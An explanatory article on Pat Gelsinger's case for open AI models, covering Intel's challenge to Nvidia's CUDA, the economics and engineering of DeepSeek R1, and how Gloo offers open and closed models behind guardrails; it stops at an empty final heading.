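# Pat Gelsinger's case for open-weight and open-source AI models

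## Open standards and open software in Gelsinger's years at Intel, 2021–2024

Pat Gelsinger is an American chip engineer and executive who argues that artificial intelligence should run on open models, which people outside the company that built them can download, run and change. He joined Intel at 18 and stayed for 30 years, as he recalled in his *Note from Pat Gelsinger to Intel* (2021). He later ran the software company VMware and returned to Intel as chief executive in February 2021. He left abruptly in December 2024, when, Fortune (2024) reported, demand for Nvidia's AI chips had reduced Intel's sales. He argues by analogy with computing history that open systems lower costs, bring in more users and builders, and eventually weaken closed incumbents. At Intel, he saw Nvidia as the closed incumbent and wanted to open the software that programmers use to access AI chips.

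### What counts as an open model

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's own servers, and the developer sells access through an API (an interface through which one program uses another). Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so a hospital or a start-up can run it on its own machines, choose the chips, and train it further on its own data.

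Open source is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, extended the term to AI in 2024. Under its definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some of the data itself, such as medical records, may stay private if the developer describes it in detail.

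Few well-known models meet that definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, when volunteers tested it, OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Google's older T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok did not. Gelsinger, like much of the industry, often calls open-weight models open source. This loose usage matters for his analogy because a programmer with the source code of Linux, the open-source operating system, can find a faulty line and fix it for everyone, while someone with only a model's weights has no such line to look for. The Open Source Initiative argues in a separate article on open weights that this limits outside contributions to "superficial fine-tuning".

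### The open letter and the complaint against Nvidia

In October 2021 Gelsinger published an "Open Letter to an Open Ecosystem" on LinkedIn. According to Phoronix's *Pat Gelsinger's Open-Source Bias, Intel's Pledge To Openness*, he timed it for the week of Intel's first Innovation conference for developers. "Innovation thrives in an open, democratized environment," he wrote. The following year Lavender, Intel's chief technology officer, quoted that sentence in *The Future Is Wide Open* and based a longer defence of Intel's policy of openness on it. Intel summarized the letter as openness, choice and trust.

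Melissa Evers, an Intel vice president, made the economic argument in an interview with the technology site TFiR, which Jack Wallen summarised. She said Intel's history rested on "horizontal competition". In this kind of competition, firms compete separately at each layer of a computer, from the chip through the operating system to the application, and the best product at each layer wins. In a vertical system, one firm supplies several layers that work properly only with one another, so a rival with a better product at one layer cannot enter the market.

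Nvidia was the vertical system Intel had in mind. In *Pat Gelsinger*, a 2021 cover interview in the trade magazine CRN, Gelsinger said that Nvidia had become "too proprietary" and called its lead in AI a bigger threat to Intel's data-centre business than the rise of Arm-based server chips. He objected both to CUDA and to Nvidia's sale of finished AI computers, its DGX line, in a market he wanted to leave to server makers such as Dell. He promised that Intel would design such systems, perhaps build a few to get the market going, and then get out.

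CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its graphics processors, or GPUs, chips that suit neural networks because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Programmers write routines in an extended form of C++, and CUDA's compiler turns them into instructions for Nvidia's hardware. Its many libraries supply finely tuned versions of common routines, especially matrix multiplication. Nvidia charges nothing for the basic platform but earns the money back on hardware, because CUDA code does not run unmodified on other companies' chips. A firm with years of CUDA code has to rewrite and retune it before it can switch to a competitor's chips.

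Intel's alternative, oneAPI, offers one programming model for ordinary processors (CPUs), GPUs, and FPGAs, which are chips that customers can reconfigure after purchase. It also covers competitors' products, including Nvidia's GPUs. Evers described it as a collection of open specifications and open-source components that Intel also packages as a product. Its programming language builds on the open standard SYCL. Intel later released SYCLomatic, which the company's *News & Events* page describes as an open-source tool for moving CUDA code to SYCL.

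Gelsinger conceded to CRN that oneAPI did not match CUDA feature for feature. He said oneAPI reached further down towards the hardware, while CUDA reached further up towards the application, where Intel still had to fill in the missing parts. Code in a common language can run on every chip, but making it run fast is a large job because somebody still has to tune the libraries for each one.

He also gave CRN an explanation of Nvidia's position that fits awkwardly with his complaint about lock-in. He said Nvidia had held a performance lead of ten times or more for a decade and then got lucky because AI happened. If so, customers came for the better chip, and CUDA helped keep them. Opening the software would do little for Intel until it had hardware that people wanted to move to. When asked how Intel would take share from Nvidia, Gelsinger said it had to deliver great products, "Period. Full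 stop," which suggests that he saw this too.

### "Shallow and small"

By December 2023 he was bolder. At the launch of new Intel chips in New York, he called the moat that CUDA gives Nvidia against competitors "shallow and small" and said the whole industry wanted to be rid of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO attacks Nvidia on AI*.

For training, Gelsinger pointed to Google, OpenAI and the compiler project MLIR, which he saw as moving AI work to a "Pythonic programming layer". Most AI researchers write in Python, using frameworks such as PyTorch, and rarely write CUDA code themselves. If the framework and its compiler can translate the same Python into instructions for any chip, researchers can switch chips without rewriting their code. He thought inference, which means running a model after training, was even simpler: "There is no CUDA dependency." A finished model is a file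 of weights plus a description of how to combine them, and any sufficiently powerful chip can do the arithmetic.

The engineering argument is mostly right, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion Gelsinger wanted. PyTorch is open source, but on Nvidia's hardware it works by calling CUDA's libraries, so an open layer has worked well on top of a closed one. Inference software also needs routines tuned for each chip, and Nvidia had a long head start in writing them. Gelsinger didn't rely on this argument alone. In the same appearance he said that Intel would compete for AI spending with its processors, with its accelerators (chips specialised for AI) and by manufacturing other firms' designs, including Nvidia's.

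He returned to the theme in April 2024 at Intel's Vision conference. The Next Platform's *With Gaudi 3 and Xeon 6, AI Workloads Will Come Our Way* (2024) reports him saying that industry was "quickly moving away" from CUDA and towards PyTorch and "community models from Hugging Face", the site where developers share open models. He promised that Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator would beat Nvidia's H100 by 50 per cent at inference for a fraction of the price. He also presented Intel's coming Xeon 6 server processors as able to run the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights), one of the models that failed the Open Source Initiative's test.

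Intel also joined the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 to promote open AI development, and it lists itself as a founding member of the Open Platform for Enterprise AI, a 2024 project. Intel describes the platform as a way for companies to assemble generative-AI systems from several suppliers' parts. Gelsinger's Vision speech presented open models chiefly as work for Intel's chips. His pitch was that a company could download Llama and run it on the Xeons it already owned, next to its databases. Companies that rent a closed model don't have this option, because the model's developer chooses the chip.

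Buyers did not follow him. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $22.1 billion, up 265 per cent in a year, and its sales have multiplied since. In October 2024 Gelsinger told investors that Gaudi would miss its $500 million sales target for the year, and he named the software's ease of use among the causes. Nvidia's revenue is a crude measure of how strongly CUDA holds customers, since it also reflects the speed of Nvidia's chips and their networking. Gaudi comes close to a direct test, because Intel sold it at a low price with open software, and by Gelsinger's account the software still put buyers off.

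### What was open in the precedents

In the CRN interview, Gelsinger cited Wi-Fi, PCIe, USB and the "industry-standard server" as historical evidence. The first three are open standards, which are published specifications that many firms may build to. PCIe, for instance, specifies how an expansion card communicates with the rest of a computer, but the makers of the card and the processor choose their own designs and may keep them secret. Open-source code is more open because anyone can take the working product itself and change it.

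A shared interface can greatly benefit the maker of a proprietary chip. Suppose a customer will pay $5,000 for a server, and a single supplier charges $4,000 for the box, the disks and the software. That leaves at most $1,000 for the processor. If a common specification lets a dozen suppliers compete, and the price of everything except the processor falls to $3,000, the chipmaker can charge up to $2,000, or charge less and sell many more. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is the standard economics of complementary goods. The chipmaker gains this way only while its processor remains hard to replace.

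Gelsinger had run the industry-standard server programme, which gave computer makers a reference design, firmware and programming interfaces. The makers competed to build the servers, but Intel's Xeon processor was hard to replace because very few other firms may legally implement its x86 architecture. Gelsinger told CRN that the cloud would not exist without the programme. This is a large claim from an interested party, though his description of Xeon as the building block of every data centre shows that the money went to Intel.

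Gelsinger did not propose to give up that position. In October 2021, in the days around the open letter, Ian Cutress asked him whether Intel would license x86 to others and let them manufacture it elsewhere. Gelsinger answered that customers could have x86 cores as ready-made blocks if they used an Intel manufacturing process (Cutress, 2021, *Bringing Geek Back*). The pattern was similar at Intel's 2022 conference. IT-Online reported that executives from Samsung and TSMC came to support UCIe, an open standard for joining small chips from different factories into one package, and that Intel announced a scheme to let Xeon customers turn on accelerators beyond those in the basic configuration.

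Intel's work on open-source code followed the same reasoning. In the company's account of its open-source culture, an executive explained that Intel contributed to Linux, PyTorch and other projects to make sure they were "fully optimized for the Intel platform". The strategy long predates Gelsinger's return. In *Free and Open Source as Viewed by a Processor Developer*, a talk from inside Intel, Kronowitt (2008) presented two outside assessments of the company. The earlier one described it as obsessed with secrecy, while the later one credited its documentation and funding of drivers with making its systems the "hardware of choice".

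None of these cases clearly shows an open system displacing a closed incumbent. USB replaced several older connectors, but no dominant firm lost its market to it. Wi-Fi mostly created a market. PCIe replaced two earlier interfaces that Intel had itself developed and, ironically for Gelsinger's case, provided the slot through which Nvidia's GPUs entered servers with Intel processors. Nvidia does not oppose open standards in general. It worked with Intel and Arm to specify a shared 8-bit number format for AI, which Lavender cited in 2022 as an example of Intel's openness.

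The server market is the best example of a closed incumbent losing to open software. In the 1990s, companies such as Sun Microsystems sold servers with their own processors and their own versions of the Unix operating system. Linux was free, was similar enough to Unix that programs could be moved to it without much trouble, and ran on cheap standard servers from many makers. Together, Linux and these servers took most of the market. But Linux won in combination with a common server design and Intel's proprietary processors.

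CUDA has outlasted more than one open challenger. OpenCL, a standard for programming chips from any maker, appeared in 2008 with backing from Intel, AMD, Apple and Nvidia itself, but it did not displace CUDA. The comparison with Linux suggests why. Linux copied an interface that programmers already knew and came with cheaper hardware that was good enough, while programmers who switched from CUDA had to rewrite their code for chips that were slower for most of the period. Gelsinger could fairly say that open systems sometimes win, but his record at Intel does not support the stronger claim that they win because they are open.

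Open weights fit the precedents only in part. Many companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price, much as many companies once built the same server. But open weights are not a standard, since the next developer does not have to build anything compatible with a downloaded model. They are also not much like source code, though the Open Source Initiative perhaps goes too far in saying that comparisons between AI and software are "rarely productive".

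### Intel after Gelsinger

Ten months after Gelsinger left Intel, its new data-centre chief, Kevork Kechichian, publicly voiced the company's doubts about open source. Fudzilla's *Intel questions open source generosity* (2025) reports him saying that Intel probably had the largest open-source footprint in infrastructure, and that it should use this to its own advantage and "not let everyone else take it and run with it". *Intel's Open Source Future in Question* (2025), a report carried by Slashdot, adds that he said Intel never intended to leave open source.

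Intel still cut back its open-source work. It ended Clear Linux, its own version of the operating system, and from late 2025 it abandoned or archived dozens of code repositories. In 2026 it closed the programme that had promoted its open-source work to developers, along with projects that included a load balancer and a mathematics library for its own GPUs, though it kept some of its flagship projects. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shutters open-source evangelism program and archives key community projects* attributes the cuts to restructuring and cost-cutting, and notes that many of the projects were already close to dormant. Kechichian's policy probably played a part too, since a company short of money looks first at spending whose benefits it shares with competitors, such as improvements to Linux on x86 that also help AMD's processors.

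On 12 October 2026, Gelsinger's successor Lip-Bu Tan told a panel in Singapore that he was a "strong believer" in open source as the best way to drive efficiency (AsiaOne, *Intel CEO says Chinese frontier AI model adoption has been 'very fast'*, 2026). He was talking about the Chinese models DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, not Intel's code, and called the models "good enough" and cheaper to use.

This is less contradictory than it seems. Intel pays for the code it releases, and some of the benefit goes to AMD, whereas it doesn't pay for DeepSeek's models, and everyone who runs them needs chips. Users get lower prices and a wider choice of supplier in both cases. Among the companies, most of the profit tends to go to whoever owns the scarce product that the open one makes more useful, which was Intel in the server market and has so far been Nvidia in AI. Nvidia's chips run open models as readily as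 closed ones, so the spread of open models could hurt the companies that sell closed models without hurting Nvidia.

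## DeepSeek and the argument from lower costs, January–February 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek put the weights online under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. A week later, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, CTech reported. Investors reasoned that if a small company could build a leading model cheaply, with few chips, the laboratories buying chips by the hundred thousand might soon need far fewer.

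R1 was good enough to make the worry plausible. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares it with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI sold through its API. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a 2024 American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 for o1. It trailed o1 by 71.5 per cent to 75.7 on graduate-level science questions, and by a much wider margin on short factual questions. Newer models have long since surpassed both.

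Gelsinger posted his answer on X and LinkedIn the same day. He wrote that DeepSeek was a reminder of three lessons from computing history, which Colvin (2025) quotes in *Ex–Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger sees 3 reasons for optimism*. The first was that computing "obeys the gas law", so making it dramatically cheaper expands the market for it. The second was that engineering is about constraints, and the Chinese engineers had found creative solutions because their resources were limited. The third was that "Open Wins", and DeepSeek would help to reset an increasingly closed field.

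In the LinkedIn version, Gelsinger added, "Today I am an Nvidia and AI stock buyer," according to TechSpot. He had left Intel eight weeks earlier and had previously called Nvidia's moat shallow and small. The two positions are compatible, since he was now betting on demand for AI chips in general. He also wrote that open "wins every time it is given a proper shot", citing Linux, USB and Wi-Fi. "Every time" is too strong, because the open standard OpenCL had about as good a chance as a standard can get, and CUDA outlasted it.

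Gelsinger's *Wisdom* (2025), a follow-up post of 3 February, expanded on each lesson and added, under the third, that openness "enables Trust". Only the cost and engineering lessons can be tested with numbers.

### When cheaper AI means more spending

For a gas at a fixed temperature, pressure multiplied by volume stays constant, so halving the pressure doubles the volume. In Gelsinger's analogy, price is the pressure and use is the volume. Taken literally, this means that price multiplied by use, which is what customers spend, stays constant. A tenfold fall in price would bring a tenfold rise in use and leave the industry's revenue unchanged, so the analogy is a weak argument for buying Nvidia shares.

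His forecast therefore holds only if demand responds to price more strongly than a gas's volume responds to pressure. Economists measure the response of demand with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If *e* is the same at every price, use is proportional to P^(−*e*), where P is the price, and spending is proportional to P^(1−*e*). A tenfold fall in price then multiplies use by 10^*e* and spending by 10^(*e*−1).

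| Elasticity *e* | Use after a tenfold price fall | Spending after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 5 times as much | about half |
| 1 (the literal gas law) | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.3 | about 20 times as much | about double |

In the February post, Gelsinger also called the gas law the Jevons effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheap steam power. The Jevons effect is a stronger claim than the gas law. Suppose new methods cut both the computing needed for each AI answer and its price to a tenth. If *e* is the price elasticity of demand, people then ask for 10^*e* times as many answers. Total demand for computing changes by a factor of 10^(*e*−1), which means it rises only if *e* is above 1.

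Gelsinger's two predictions depend on different values of *e*. AI will become "much more broadly deployed" if *e* is above zero, which is hardly in doubt. Nvidia will gain from the price fall only if *e* is above 1, because it sells computing, not answers. Even that may not be enough. Ukrainska Pravda's *Former Intel CEO chooses DeepSeek AI model for his startup* (2025) reports that he wanted better AI in his Oura ring, hearing aid, phone and car, and the February post adds every light switch. Most of those devices would run small models on chips that Nvidia doesn't make.

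A constant elasticity is also a simplification, because demand may respond strongly while new uses keep appearing and weakly once they run out. The size of the elasticity matters more the further prices fall. Gelsinger later argued, according to Jon Peddie Research, that producing intelligence still costs far too much and needs roughly a 10,000-fold improvement. If prices fell by that much, an elasticity of 1.3 would multiply spending by about 16, while one of 0.7 would cut it to about a sixteenth.

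The formula describes a fixed product that gets cheaper. But a laboratory that learns DeepSeek's methods can also spend the same money on a better model, and this probably mattered more in 2025. Laboratories competing to have the best model have good reason to do so, and their chip orders then stay high regardless of how elastic demand is for the old model.

### Nvidia's revenue as a test

Nvidia's quarterly revenue has nearly tripled since the crash. It was about $39 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the shares fell. In the quarter to 25 October 2026 it was $115.8 billion, and the company forecast about $130 billion for the next one, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so the growth didn't come from deep price cuts.

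The investors who expected cheap models to shrink the chip market were wrong, at least over these 21 months, and Gelsinger was right to say so on the day. His explanation is harder to confirm. Revenue would have risen if *e* was well above 1, but also if *e* was below 1 and better models, new uses or a race between laboratories increased demand for other reasons. Chip purchases also reflect what buyers expect to need in a year or two, and those expectations can be wrong. One company's sales aren't enough to estimate an elasticity while all these factors are changing at once.

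It is harder still to credit open models in particular. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, splits data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from everyone else. The second group's spending grew by 195 per cent in a year, compared with about 70 per cent for the first group on the same figures. Gelsinger would predict faster growth in the second group, since cheap open models should bring in hospitals, manufacturers and start-ups that never trained a model. But that group also includes specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave, which rents computing to OpenAI, so part of its growth comes from closed models.

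A fair test would need to separate the two kinds of use, for example by tracking companies' purchases of computing after they switched from a closed model to a cheaper open one. According to the same filing, Nvidia has agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which suggests that it expects open models to help sell chips.

### The engineering Gelsinger praised

Critics had said DeepSeek's breakthroughs were smaller than they first appeared. Gelsinger replied in February by naming three methods. The first two, multi-head latent attention and mixture-of-experts, are part of DeepSeek-V3, the general model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and then turned into R1.

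Multi-head latent attention saves memory. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it uses all the earlier tokens to compute each new one. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In a long conversation this store, the KV cache, grows until the chip takes longer to fetch numbers than to calculate with them. DeepSeek's model uses a learned matrix to compress each token's internal representation into a much shorter list of numbers. It stores this list with a small key that records the token's position, and uses other learned matrices to recover the keys and values from the list.

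DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the model's cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 7 gigabytes instead of 52, so one chip can serve several such documents where it could previously serve one.

Mixture-of-experts reduces arithmetic by using only some of a model's weights for each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them. V3 splits large parts of the network into smaller networks called experts. In each of these parts, a router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, plus one expert that handles every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.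 If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the rest learn little and their chips sit idle. DeepSeek therefore gives each expert a number that the router adds to its score, and after every training step it lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for the dense Llama model, nearly ten times as many.

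The critics had a point about novelty. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture-of-experts in language technology to Google's GShard in 2020 and Mistral's Mixtral in January 2024, and concludes that V3's architecture built on earlier work. This also weakens the lesson about constraints, because Google was not short of chips in 2020. Other parts of V3 fit the lesson better. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The engineers had the chips exchange data while calculating, which hid most of the delay. Engineers with faster links would have had less reason to do this. Fortune (2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expressing a similar view to Gelsinger's: "More investment does not necessarily lead to more innovation."

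### Reinforcement learning and the 800,000 samples

The third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, turned V3 into a reasoning model. DeepSeek gave the model questions whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems with numerical results or coding problems with tests. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, plus a further reward if it used the required format.

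The training algorithm then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the model more likely to produce text like the high-scoring attempts. A common older algorithm trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt is going. DeepSeek saved the cost of training that second model. R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by this method alone, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the mathematics competition.

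Gelsinger wrote that the method could produce a leading reasoning model "with just 800K reasoning data samples", but he attached the number to the wrong stage of training. The R1 paper reports 804,745 samples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate finished examples. About 627,000 of them concern reasoning, and nearly all the rest are general tasks such as writing and translation. The reasoning samples were mostly a product of reinforcement learning rather than an input to it. DeepSeek had a model that had already been through reinforcement learning write several answers to each question, and kept the correct ones.

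Correcting the error partly helps his case. The paper's list of reinforcement-learning data contains only about 80,000 reasoning questions, a tenth of his figure. But the method needs little data because it uses a lot of computing instead. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or more than five million attempts, many of them thousands of tokens long. He was also right that DeepSeek avoided process reward modelling, in which another model grades every step of the reasoning, but DeepSeek did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer.

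### The training bill

The cost figure that alarmed investors, $5.576 million, is roughly what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" calculates it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 time, nearly all of it for the initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Because the figure covers only chip rental, it also excludes salaries and the cost of data. V3's final training also used examples from an early R1-type model, and the report's cost table has no entry for building that model.

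Much of the press, including NDTV, attached the figure to R1. A later version of the R1 paper puts the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 to create the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1 itself, again at $2 an hour. With V3 included, the total is about $5.9 million.

Gelsinger told TechCrunch that "all evidence is that it's 10-50x cheaper in their training than o1", a remark quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger's startup chose China's DeepSeek instead of OpenAI*. OpenAI has never published what o1 cost to train, and the R1 paper's comparison table leaves o1's size and architecture blank. If the $5.9 million figure for training R1 is right, his range puts o1's cost between about $59 million and $290 million, which is plausible, but he had no way to check it.

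He conceded in the same interview that "You will never have full transparency", because most of the work took place in China. But DeepSeek had published its chip hours and OpenAI had not, so the figure missing from his comparison was OpenAI's. Others doubted DeepSeek's account of its hardware. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about. Wilkins, in *Former Intel CEO Says After Seeing DeepSeek, He's Done With OpenAI*, notes that Wang offered no evidence. A hidden stock of chips would make DeepSeek's research budget much larger and its engineers less constrained, but it would not by itself change the cost of V3's final run.

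A comparison with Llama 3.1 is more reliable because Meta published its training hours. Tom's Hardware cites DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 with one-eleventh of the computing used for the 405-billion-parameter version. V3's mixture-of-experts design explains most of that gap, since the two models were trained on similar amounts of text and V3 needs about a tenth of the operations per token. This puts V3 at the lower end of Gelsinger's range, though his comparison was with a different model.

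He may also have had prices in mind. At launch, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. But OpenAI could add a large markup while o1 had few rivals, so the price gap is poor evidence of what either company spent on training.

### Savings from engineering and savings from openness

Low cost and openness in AI are separable, although Gelsinger's post presented them as connected. DeepSeek's attention method and mixture-of-experts design would have cut its costs by just as much if it had kept its weights private and only sold access. A closed laboratory can use the same methods, and may have been doing so already.

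Openness saves users money in a different way. Anyone can copy R1's weights for free, so a company that hosts the model doesn't have to recover the cost of training it, and competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. However, part of the saving is only a cost shifted to the developer. DeepSeek still paid for the training, and a developer that gives its model away has to find the money somewhere else.

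Downloading a model does not always make it cheap to use. Zhao and colleagues report that third-party software called KTransformers can run the full V3 model on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens a second. Running nonstop, such a server produces about 1.7 million tokens a day, which would have cost less than $4 at DeepSeek's launch price for R1, a model of the same size. The server would take more than seven years to pay for itself, even with free electricity. Large hosts have far lower costs per token because they spread the model's experts over many chips and serve many users at once. The owner of the small server mainly gains control over the model and the data. Gelsinger also stressed this control when he said that his engineers at Gloo were running R1 and could only have accessed o1 through an API.

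The clearest saving from openness comes from building on a released model instead of starting from scratch. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes new "Chimera" models assembled from the weights DeepSeek had released. DeepSeek likewise made six smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on its 800,000 samples. Gelsinger said it was perhaps a little embarrassing for the Western technology community that the Chinese were the ones reminding it of the power of open ecosystems. DeepSeek's use of Llama suggests that the ecosystem was already partly Western.

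Gelsinger's example of reuse was the Allen Institute for AI, the maker of OLMo. He wrote that "in just a week" it had shown that its recipe for post-training, the stage after a model's initial training, could surpass V3. The institute did announce such a result on 30 January, though the comparison was with V3 and not R1. But it had applied the recipe to Llama 3.1, and it had published the recipe the previous November, two months before R1 came out. So the example shows how much an outside group can do with another developer's open weights, in this case Meta's.

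The spread of methods is a weaker argument for open weights, because a company can publish a method without releasing the model. Google described GShard in a paper, and DeepSeek's rivals could have learned about its attention method from the technical report alone. They needed the weights to run the model themselves, check DeepSeek's benchmark scores independently or build a Chimera.

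## Open models at Gloo and Gelsinger's later statements, 2025–2026

Gelsinger called the third of the three lessons in his February 2025 post, that openness wins and "enables Trust", the most critical. He argued that a search engine only connects people with websites, while a model blends what it has learned into one fluent answer and presents it as truth. Users therefore need to know whether the answers are accurate and fit their values. He concluded that AI "must be open, transparent, verifiable, benchmarked and measured against standards".

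Gelsinger had a business interest in open models. Gloo sells software to churches, Christian universities and charities. He had sat on its board since 2018 and invested in it, and in March 2025 he became its executive chairman and head of technology, as Silicon UK's *Pat Gelsinger Joins Faith-Based Tech Company Gloo* reported. In the same week he joined Playground Global, which funds young hardware companies.

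### What an outsider can check

In a July interview for SiliconANGLE's *Faith Tech* (2026), Gelsinger said that the major models are only 60 to 70 per cent accurate when they quote the Bible. His worry about accuracy is reasonable, because someone who reads a slightly wrong verse in a confidently worded paragraph has little reason to look it up.

But a tester can find this error as easily in a closed model as in an open one, by asking for a thousand verses through the API and comparing the answers with a printed Bible. If all thousand are right, the tester can be about 95 per cent sure that the error rate on similar questions is below 0.3 per cent (roughly 3 divided by the number of questions). So a model can be "benchmarked and measured against standards" without being open, although Gelsinger does not distinguish the two in his sentence.

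Downloadable weights also let a user keep the same file, and so be sure that next year's model is the one that passed the test. A church can try the model on confidential pastoral questions without sending them to anyone. Researchers can record the numbers that pass between the model's layers, look for patterns that accompany false answers, and alter the weights to see whether the behaviour changes. A user who finds a fault can train the model further to correct it, but other people can also modify the model to remove its safeguards.

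A model's weights don't show what text the developer trained it on, what the developer filtered out, or what the developer told the people who rated the model's answers. When users ask R1 about the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square, for example, it tends to refuse or to give the Chinese government's view. Anyone with the weights can document this behaviour and try to train it away, but they can't tell from the weights whether it came from the text DeepSeek collected or from a later stage of training that taught it deliberately. The weights also don't show in readable form why the model gave a particular answer. R1 writes out its reasoning, but that reasoning is also generated text and may omit whatever determined the answer.

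OLMo's developer publishes the training data as well as the weights, so a researcher can search the data for the documents behind the model's wrong claims. Gelsinger's demand for transparency is therefore a better argument for strictly open-source models than for open-weight ones like R1, which he was praising.

Values are harder to check than quotations because there is no printed text to compare them with. Catholics and Baptists would grade some of the same answers differently, and no benchmark can settle who is right. With open weights, each group can train its own version of the model. This is probably the best argument for openness that one can draw from Gelsinger's post, although he didn't spell it out.

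### Kallm and the models Gloo sells

In January 2025 Gelsinger told TechCrunch that Gloo, whose engineers were already running DeepSeek's R1, would rebuild its Kallm assistant on an open foundation within two weeks. In March, Silicon UK still reported that Gloo would use DeepSeek's model, and gave the open licence and ease of integration as Gelsinger's reasons.

By April, Gloo had a website for an initiative called Gloo Open. Gloo's *The future of AI is open* describes Kallm as a suite of language models that combines open-source models with "trusted content". In it, Gloo promises "full transparency with oversight of training data, model decisions, and ethical safeguards". Gloo could not have kept that promise for a model built on R1, because DeepSeek has not published R1's training data. The site invited developers to join a waiting list and offered no weights to download. Gloo may have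 rebuilt Kallm on time for its own use, but outsiders couldn't check, which openness was supposed to let them do.

Gloo now offers developers a catalogue of other companies' models. Its *Supported Models Legacy* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 for an older service that Gloo is phasing out. The November 2026 catalogue in *Supported Models* includes Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT models, as well as OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS and many other open models. Gelsinger told SiliconANGLE that customers could "pick whatever model you like" and that Gloo would put guardrails around it to make it good.

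Gloo's *Endpoint Types* describes two ways for developers to use a model. They can send requests straight to it, or pay 6.5 per cent more for a guarded service in which Gloo screens, moderates and aligns the answers. Gelsinger said that for Bible quotations, Gloo adds its own technology on top of the major models and guarantees complete accuracy. He didn't describe the method, but the obvious one, copying each verse from a stored Bible instead of relying on the model's memory, would work equally well with a closed model.

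In February 2025, Gelsinger wanted people to trust a model because they could examine it. Gloo's customers can now use models that only their developers can examine, because Gloo's guardrails check the outputs. Checking outputs may well be better engineering, since inspecting the weights would not by itself correct a misquoted Bible verse. But a church that buys the service has to trust Gloo's view of which answers are acceptable. Gelsinger's reasons for wanting to examine models also apply to the guardrails, which Gloo sells as an online service, much as OpenAI sells GPT.

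He seems to have a similar arrangement in mind for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In an October 2026 interview with the investment firm a16z, as summarised by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, he said that agents would need an equivalent of VMware's software, a layer in which people set policies, write a "constitution" for the agents and watch them on dashboards. He also remains concerned about values. He told The Information in 2026 that models will be embedded in everything and "we need those to be good", by which he meant morally good.

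Open weights have a practical advantage for Gloo's customers when a developer retires a model. According to Gloo's *Model Lifecycle*, providers decide when to retire a model and can withdraw it faster than any notice period. OpenAI retired an image model, gpt-image-1, on 23 October 2026, and Gloo now sends requests for it to the successor. Gloo marks these responses so that customers can spot the change, but a church that tested the old model has to test the new one. Hosts drop open models too, but a customer with the weights can move the same model to another host or run it on its own machine.

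Gloo went public in November 2025 and expected revenue of $195 million in 2026, from a business that also includes messaging, marketing and fundraising services. Its surcharge brings in 65 cents on $10 of guarded use, whoever made the model, so it doesn't favour open models. If a customer switches to an open model at a tenth of the price, Gloo earns less unless use rises tenfold, as in Gelsinger's gas law.

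### A benchmark for flourishing

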